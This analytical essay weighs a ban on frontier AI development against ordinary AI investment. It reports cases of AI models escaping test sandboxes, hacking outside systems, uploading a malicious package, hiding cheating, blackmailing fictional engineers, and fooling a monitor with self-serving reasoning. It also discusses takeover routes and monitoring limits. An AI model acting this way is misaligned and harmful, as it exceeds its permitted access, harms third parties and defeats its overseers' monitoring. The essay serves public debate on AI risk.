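# Should building frontier AI be banned? Extinction risk, ordinary AI investment, and the objections from enforcement and escalation

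## Frontier AI, superintelligence and the calls to stop building them

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the best existing ones, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop it, because they think a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and cause human extinction. Many of them don't object to the rest of the AI industry, and would let companies keep running and adapting existing models and let investors keep funding that work. Opponents of a ban either dispute the size of the risk or accept it and doubt that a ban would work.

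### Building a model and using one

A frontier model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, websites and computer code through the model. At each step the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the model can write essays and programs. Developers don't program these abilities in by hand, and researchers can still explain only parts of how a trained model produces its output.

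Most of the expense is arithmetic. Engineers estimate the amount with a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A hypothetical model with 10¹² parameters, trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip commonly used as a yardstick for computing capacity, can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Training the model in four months would therefore take around 30,000 H100s and tens of megawatts of electricity.

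The next stage is post-training. A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers. The developer also gives it problems in mathematics, programming or office work, scores its attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This stage produces much of the skill of today's agents, which are models that can run code and use websites over many steps.

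Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation than training it. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the invented model uses one 60-billionth of the computation in its pretraining run. An insurer that wants the model to handle claims can give it instructions and documents, or fine-tune it with a short extra round of training on its own cases. Here, "ordinary AI investment" means this sort of spending, along with spending on narrow systems. Inference for hundreds of millions of users also fills large data centers, often with the same chips used for training, so a building full of H100s could be doing either job.

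In 2023 the gap in computation seemed a natural place to draw a legal line, with a rule applying above some threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers agreed the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a system's power. It is disputed whether the proxy still holds now that post-training contributes so much to that power.

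### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as driving or predicting protein structures. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, performs nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as humans do. Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all of them.

That last definition varies from writer to writer, which matters for any attempt to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The launch announcement, Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's site now carries under a later date, uses "most" instead. A model could meet the second definition years before the first. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines it by power, as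 AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A regulator could at least try to test a model against a list of tasks, but it is hard to see how one would test whether a model is more powerful than a nation.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, and a model can learn to score well without learning to do what people wanted. The resulting failures have so far ranged from nuisances to security breaches. Supporters of a ban expect that the first serious failure of a superintelligent system could leave humanity unable to recover.

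As of December 2026, frontier AI is close enough to AGI that people disagree about whether it has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported concern in *AISN #81* that Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behavior. Also in September, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had defeated the best mathematicians for almost a century, as Smith (2026) noted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Over the summer, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide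 the cheating, Axios reported. None of this amounts to superintelligence under the definitions above.

### Bans, pauses and licenses

Public argument runs together four policies that would work quite differently.

A permanent ban forbids building superintelligence, with no provision for ending the ban. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, proposed one in September 2026 and separately demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI development. A conditional ban also has no end date, but it ends if stated conditions are met. A pause stops frontier development for a set time or until rules are in place. Licensing lets any developer go ahead after satisfying a regulator that the system is safe. Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, asked in *Statement* for licenses both before development and before release. He also asked for a halt on the most dangerous capabilities,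 above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.

One way to distinguish the four is by who has to act before building can resume. A six-month pause expires without anyone acting. Under a conditional ban, governments have to agree that the conditions hold. Under licensing, the developer has to provide evidence that it qualifies. These categories can overlap, since a license for which no company can qualify is a ban in practice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 Statement, described its proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of the logic, but a company that cannot meet the requirement is still barred from building.

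### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The first of these demands to reach a wide public was for a pause. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

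Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the danger of extinction by AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader from Meta did. The statement proposes no remedy, which probably helps explain why people racing to build the technology signed it.

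The proposed remedies became stricter in 2025. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its argument, and called for an international halt. The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions are met. Scientists would have to reach a "broad" consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there would have to be "strong" support from the public.

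The institute named nobody to judge whether either condition holds, and gave no measure of "broad" or "strong".

The signatories were a deliberately unusual political mix. Besides Hinton, Bengio and Russell, they included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. At one point the Statement's page listed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a matching petition by the group Ekō. Another page on the institute's site gives 134,015, perhaps a later count.

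The institute released a poll with the Statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It added that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and briefly stated what proponents and critics believe. Asked how such AI should be developed, 30% answered never, and 34% would allow it only after somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. The institute publicized the combined 64%. Some 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and another 16% fell in between.

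So fewer than a third of respondents chose anything like a permanent ban. The larger figure is consistent with support for a conditional ban, but a strict licensing law would satisfy many of the same people. Tegmark's summary at the launch, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", stretches the data further, because it counts everyone except the 5% who chose the fastest option. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that, in separate questions, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. But among the respondents who knew least about AI, 39% also supported unrestricted development, even though that group's favorite approach was heavy regulation, so some people were evidently agreeing with whatever they read.

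### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he judged today's models to be low-risk. Coxon asked for a coordinated slowdown, possibly with a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, rather than a permanent ban.

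Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but reached far smaller audiences. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since a majority of Americans had turned against new data centers earlier that year. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the reach of Coxon's post is not evidence for or against the risk of extinction.

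Some critics saw the warnings as advertising, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors incumbents (Curi, Mills and Fried, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Coxon answered that he had nothing left to gain from Anthropic's valuation because he had quit two months before his equity would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). His answer rebuts the charge against him, but it does less to defend the companies, whose executives kept their shares.

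Politicians responded within days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former UK Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the industry slow down together, and Smith records that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. They endorsed a slower pace rather than a ban, as had more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies in an open letter in July. At the United Nations later in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

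American opinion after the resignation looks much as it did the year before. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the AP-NORC research center, reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", by 76% to 54%. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a new Bryson Gillette survey that asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence by name, and 58% opposed companies building it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll that same month, led with the finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These answers are compatible, since a person can oppose superintelligence and still want AI to go on improving. It is harder to say whether a law can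 achieve both.

### Where the sides part

Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree on five questions.

1. Can a law draw a line that catches the systems people fear and leaves ordinary AI alone, and will the line still be in the right place after a few years of better training methods?
2. Could inspectors detect a developer who crossed it in secret?
3. Would rival states, the United States and China above all, join such a ban and keep to it?
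4. If a state refused, could the others enforce the ban without starting a war?
5. How likely does extinction have to be, and how much would a ban have to reduce that likelihood, to justify giving up or delaying what more capable AI could do?

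## The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban disagree about how likely extinction is, but their reasoning is similar. Yudkowsky and Soares give the longest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who were defending their own AI work, call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on similar reasoning. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, gives a shorter version for general readers in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay in the magazine Persuasion.

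Their shared argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its developers want, or how to check which goals it has.
3. If a superintelligence had the wrong goals, humanity could not recover from the mistake.
4. Nobody can say in advance how large a training run, or which new method, would produce a dangerous system.
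5. Development therefore has to stop well short of that point, in every country.

Hardly anyone disputes that the companies are trying to build superintelligence. Miotti quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". It is less certain whether they will succeed soon, but Scher and colleagues think they might, mainly because the companies also want AI systems to take over AI research, which could reduce the remaining time to months or a few years.

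### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the premise that training shapes a model's behavior without directly setting the drives behind it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Many different drives could produce the same good behavior in training, then lead to different behavior once the system has new options.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored humans who found energy-rich food, and so produced a taste for sweetness. People later used chemistry to invent sucralose, which satisfies that taste but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to earn human approval might discover that drugging people earns more of it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real result to be stranger and harder to foresee.

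A system can achieve almost any goal more fully with more energy, land and computers, and humans are using all of these. People destroy orangutans' habitat without disliking orangutans, because they want the land for something else. A superintelligence could likewise get rid of humans without hating them. Only a narrow set of goals would leave people room to flourish, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect training to produce one of them. They limit this claim to systems built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, so a much better science of AI could change their answer.

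Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *More Was Possible*, complains that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. The evolutionary analogy is an obvious one to question. Unlike evolution, which could not notice the human sweet tooth in a draft and revise it, AI developers can test drafts, and they also choose the training data. Miotti answers that developers can't interpret what they are testing. Dario Amodei has said that we understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

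Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social impact at Stanford, rejects the premise in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti. He writes that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, so a superintelligence would sit and wait for input. That describes chatbots better than agents, which people now leave to work for hours on their own. The practical question is whether an agent will carry out its instructions in ways its developers would have forbidden, and there is now some evidence on that.

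### The evidence from 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret string. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error.

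Claude Mythos 5 caused the worst incident. After getting online, it registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Throughout, Mythos 5's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this and said the incidents were closer to operational failures, but it changed its mind in a longer assessment in September. Its researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much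 more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic called the problem biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and also called its behavior reckless.

Anthropic's pre-release audits also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. When the company later ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half when the company removed that reasoning. This fairly directly supports the claim that developers cannot reliably instill the behavior they want or check for it.

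Opponents of a ban can also cite the same assessment. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. Those figures need careful interpretation because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and some models correctly said the setting was a simulation.

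Part of the explanation for Mythos 5 is how Anthropic chose between two versions it had trained, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without these exercises because employees found it more usable and its slightly worse alignment scores fell within normal variation. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, extra alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning, although the company never found a single root cause. It is encouraging that ordinary training helped, but the episode shows that even a company that worries about alignment more than most can release the worse-aligned model because it is nicer to use.

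Kaplan found OpenAI's similar incident in July reassuring. After escaping its test environment, the system finished its assigned task and reported the results, which he took to show that it had no aims of its own. But he was writing the day after the news broke, and Axios later reported that the agents had tried to hide their cheating. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were just waiting for instructions.

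A second body of evidence concerns how far good behavior spreads beyond the situations developers train on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers or sabotaged research when a test gave them the chance. Training a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

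Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. A developer who relied on that method would get a good test score but a model that was not much safer. The most useful data, which looked quite different from the test, were conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best results on the original tests with one twenty-eighth of the text, and it did better on a broader assessment.

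So training can teach something more general than a list of approved actions, which counts against the bleakest reading of the sucralose analogy. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that depend on reading that reasoning will therefore have less information.

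These experiments, none of which involved a superintelligence, show that a leading developer can't yet guarantee how its models will behave in unfamiliar conditions. They aren't evidence that a more capable model would acquire alien goals, since the misbehavior in the Claude incidents was closer to excessive zeal at an assigned task. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible partly because Anthropic improved its models by letting them fail, investigating and training again, a process that works only while people survive the failures.

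### Why one failure might be the last

Scher and colleagues accept that humanity would probably survive most other disasters associated with AI, including wars and engineered pandemics. They consider misaligned superintelligence different because it could leave people unable to respond. It might kill humans deliberately to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

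To explain how an AI could defeat humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares point to advantages that even a system no smarter than a moderately gifted person would have. It could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without rest. It could pay or blackmail humans to act for it, break into the computers that run infrastructure, and eventually control robots. They don't claim to know which route it would take. They compare this to playing the chess program Stockfish, which you can be confident will beat you even though you can't predict its moves.

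But chess gives both sides equal pieces. A competent player with a large enough head start can beat Stockfish, and humanity would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. Nobody knows how much that head start would help against a superintelligence. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that it doesn't settle: whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

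### Likely extinction, or a chance nobody should take

How much force these doubts have depends on which kind of supporter they are aimed at. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty makes a slightly weaker claim, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome". To believe either, you have to think that training will probably not produce the system its developers intended, that the resulting system will probably turn on humanity or push it aside, and that it will probably succeed.

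Scher and colleagues mostly agree with that outlook, but they rest their policy case on a lower probability. They write that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

This version needs much weaker premises. If each of the three steps above has only a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%, which is still above 10%. The Lawfare review's objection that a step is unproven therefore challenges Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence but does little against the 10% argument. The evidence from 2026 also fits the 10% argument better, because it gives reason to doubt that alignment will work without showing that it will fail.

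People who make the weaker argument, from a 10% chance of extinction, have to explain why no milder policy would do. Almost any alternative is better than near-certain extinction, but at 10% it matters a great deal what people would give up under a ban and whether the ban would work. A milder policy that removed most of the risk might be preferable.

### Stopping early, and everywhere

The mildest alternative is to wait for clearer signs of danger. Scher and colleagues reply that there is no reliable way to predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. They also want to stop before anyone trains such a model, because afterwards governments would have to police how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would take far more intrusive controls.

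Delay also makes a ban harder to keep. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After *n* years, the requirement is

computation after *n* years = computation today ÷ 3ⁿ

After five years of this trend, a training run that needs 30,000 H100 chips today would need about 120 chips for the same length of time. Inspectors would have a much harder time finding a facility that small. The trend is also an average, and a single invention can exceed it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of typical progress.

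Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, though they say they are unhappy about it. They argue that limiting computation alone would let capabilities keep rising through better methods. Miotti similarly warns that within a few years, building superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

An early halt might leave alignment researchers working on models that lack the problems they most need to understand, because they can study only the failures that existing models display. Anthropic, for example, had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until Mythos 5 broke into real systems. Supporters can accept this and still prefer a halt, since people can recover from a late discovery but, in their view, not from a misaligned superintelligence.

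The argument for including every country is that any country left out could keep building. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else might reach the frontier in a couple of years. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, concedes that some governments may not believe in the danger and may be reckless enough to go ahead, so it calls for real monitoring and strict enforcement. Solving alignment in one laboratory would not remove the problem either, because, as Miotti points out, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution.

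### Why not licenses, defenses or AI researchers?

Scher and colleagues object to licensing because nobody knows how to align an advanced AI, "including regulators". Without a reliable test, an inspector can't tell a safe superintelligence from one that merely behaves well during the inspection. The best reply is that an inspector who isn't satisfied can refuse a license. Kaplan, who opposes a ban, wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, and a strict regulator could block a superintelligence while letting less dangerous models through. But it would have to resist companies with billions of dollars at stake while relying on tests like the ones that missed the problem in Mythos 5. A national license would also do nothing about developers abroad.

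Another proposal is to build defenses and adapt, as societies have with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues expect AI to produce at least one weapon, most obviously a biological one, that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against. They think attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defense eventually wins. Kaplan answers that an AI that could design a virus could also design the vaccine, and that one that finds thousands of software flaws could probably fix them nearly as fast. Developers can help by giving defenders first use. Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking ability.

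That is a good answer for software but a weaker one for pandemics, because people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the virus spreads by itself. It doesn't address the main fear, a misaligned superintelligence. Defending against one would presumably require an equally capable AI on the human side, and someone would have to align that AI first.

The last alternative is to have AI do the alignment research. OpenAI once had a team with this goal but disbanded it, and it is a central aim of Anthropic's alignment work. Scher and colleagues argue that early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. The plan also requires AIs that are already trustworthy, or a way to get honest work out of untrustworthy ones.

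The first half of this objection is less convincing than it once was. A system that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem might well contribute to alignment research, and Claude already does in a small way. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude wrote the advice that worked so well as training data, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19 times higher.

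The second half is more convincing. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but no such check exists for a claim that a new training method will keep a superintelligence honest. The essay *Returning to ARC* says that even optimists about monitoring and control usually expect these methods to fail at some point, when people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even if someone points it out. Its author has no idea when that will happen, and thinks the methods could plausibly all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

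## The case for treating frontier development differently from other AI investment

Supporters of a ban who would leave other AI spending to the market reason as follows:

1. The extinction risk comes from creating more capable general systems.
2. Much of the economic value of AI comes from applying existing systems or building narrow ones.
3. The people who fund frontier development put everyone else at risk, and nothing makes them pay for it.
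4. So governments have a reason to restrict frontier development, and they can do it without restricting the rest.

### A cost that investors do not pay

Economists use the term "external cost" for harm that a transaction does to people outside it, such as the neighbors who breathe a factory's smoke. Frontier AI would be an extreme case. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, and value each life at $1 million, far below the $10 million or more that US agencies use. Suppose also that the developer is worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was after its latest funding round according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Then:

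expected cost to everyone = 0.001 × 8.2 billion people × $1 million ≈ $8 trillion

expected cost to shareholders = 0.001 × $965 billion ≈ $1 billion

A run expected to earn $20 billion in profit would look excellent to shareholders, even though the expected harm is 400 times larger. The probability is invented, but it doesn't affect the ratio between the two losses. The shareholders' financial stake is about 1/8,500 of what humanity stands to lose.

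If frontier AI caused human extinction, shareholders would die too. But an investor who declines to fund a dangerous project gives up the return for certain, and is safer only if nobody else funds it.

Better information wouldn't make markets account for extinction risk. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it told prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Nolan adds that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. His 2023 remark, which natezsharpe quotes in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, was about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which is broader than extinction. Investors had heard such warnings for years and had still given the company $141 billion, by the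 count in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). They weren't necessarily being foolish, because a share price only has to reflect futures in which there is still a stock market.

Two ordinary checks on corporate risk-taking, insurance and the company's legal form, are also weak here. Insurers normally charge more for dangerous activities, but Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This lets directors consider the risk to outsiders, but under Delaware law only stockholders can sue them for failing to do so. A trust with no financial stake will elect most of the directors, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like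 a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

External costs alone do not justify treating frontier development differently from other AI investment. Ordinary AI also has external costs, including scams, lost jobs and higher electricity bills, so the argument would justify regulating both. The difference is that legislatures and courts can respond to those harms after they happen, but could not respond after human extinction. Frontier development also has external benefits, since a company that invents a cure for a disease captures only part of its value. An economist would have to count both the external costs and the external benefits before concluding that investors put too much money into frontier development.

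### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre has developed the most detailed version of the distinction. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the severe danger arises when all three are high. He would prohibit systems that match or exceed top human ability on all three, at least until their developers can guarantee control.

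Aguirre's "Tool AI" lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability. The Go program AlphaGo is far better than any human but can only play Go. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only within a narrow task. A general question-answering system may know a great deal but does nothing until someone asks. A personal assistant could be both general and autonomous, provided it was not very capable. Each missing property limits the damage a system can do, because a narrow system cannot apply its skill elsewhere, a system without autonomy needs a person to act on its advice, and people can outwit a less capable one.

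Aguirre accepts that AI tools can do harm. In *Engineering the future*, the web version of a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he compares Tool AI to a chainsaw and full AGI to a pet tiger. He expects tools to displace many workers and to make fraud and manipulation easier, and he would tightly restrict the public release of powerful models. So even he would regulate much of ordinary AI, but he would let it continue. He thinks it would remain "an enormous industry", with companies making smaller systems better and more specialized, and he accepts that some medical advances would be delayed.

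This scheme has become harder to apply since early 2025, when autonomy was the property AI systems most obviously lacked and natezsharpe could classify Claude and GPT-4 as intelligent and general but "not agentic planners". Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Futurum Group reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, and attributes the rise mainly to business customers and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Much of the new commercial value therefore comes from systems that have all three properties to a substantial degree. Read strictly, Aguirre's rule might forbid some of the industry's best-selling products. A looser reading would allow them because they fall short of top human ability in some respects, but it would leave a smaller margin than he had in mind.

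Autonomy also isn't entirely fixed when a developer trains a model. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent, without further training, by feeding its answers back to it in a loop and letting it run commands on a computer. Some of the risk therefore comes from how people use a model, so a regulator would have to watch use as well as development. Aguirre partly allows for this by proposing limits on how fast AI systems may run as well as on how much computation goes into them.

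### Bombs and reactors

Nuclear technology is the usual precedent for stopping a dangerous activity while letting a profitable one continue. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries may run nuclear power stations but may not build bombs, and inspectors check compliance. Aguirre likens AI chips to enriched uranium because large quantities of both are scarce, expensive and hard to make.

The nuclear analogy fits well in one respect, which is shared equipment. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs use about 90%, but the same centrifuges can make either. A country that has enriched uranium to 4% has done roughly two-thirds of the work of reaching weapons grade. Governments still treat civilian and weapons enrichment differently, because an inspector can take a sample and measure the enrichment. AI has no comparable measurement. The amount of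 computation used in a training run measures the developer's effort and is only an indirect indicator of how dangerous the resulting model is.

The nuclear analogy is much weaker when it comes to money. An electricity company doesn't sell more power because its government has built a bomb, whereas an AI company that trains a more capable model sells it to the same customers the following month, often at a higher price. As natezsharpe concedes, the incentives to build AGI may be much stronger than those behind the technologies that governments have restricted in the past. Separating the two kinds of AI investment would mean asking companies to give up their next product, which reactor owners never had to do.

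### Where the money and computation go

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The money will go mostly to data centers, chips and other equipment. Including Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

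Most existing AI computing capacity is not used for frontier development. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its computing power goes to its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies and also provides access to some of Google's models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half of its chips to choose which ads and posts to show people. Other companies use computing power to run freely available models, generate images, or work on robotics and biology.

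Frontier developers also use much of their computation to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computation in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training and serving users. Development had a larger share in 2024, when OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Close to 70% of that total went to developing models.

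These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much of the world's AI computing a ban would affect. Epoch AI's central figures for the five developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. It puts the world's working total at around 16 million. If the other four divide their computation as OpenAI does:

frontier research and training ≈ (6.1 million ÷ 16 million) × ½ ≈ 19% of the world total

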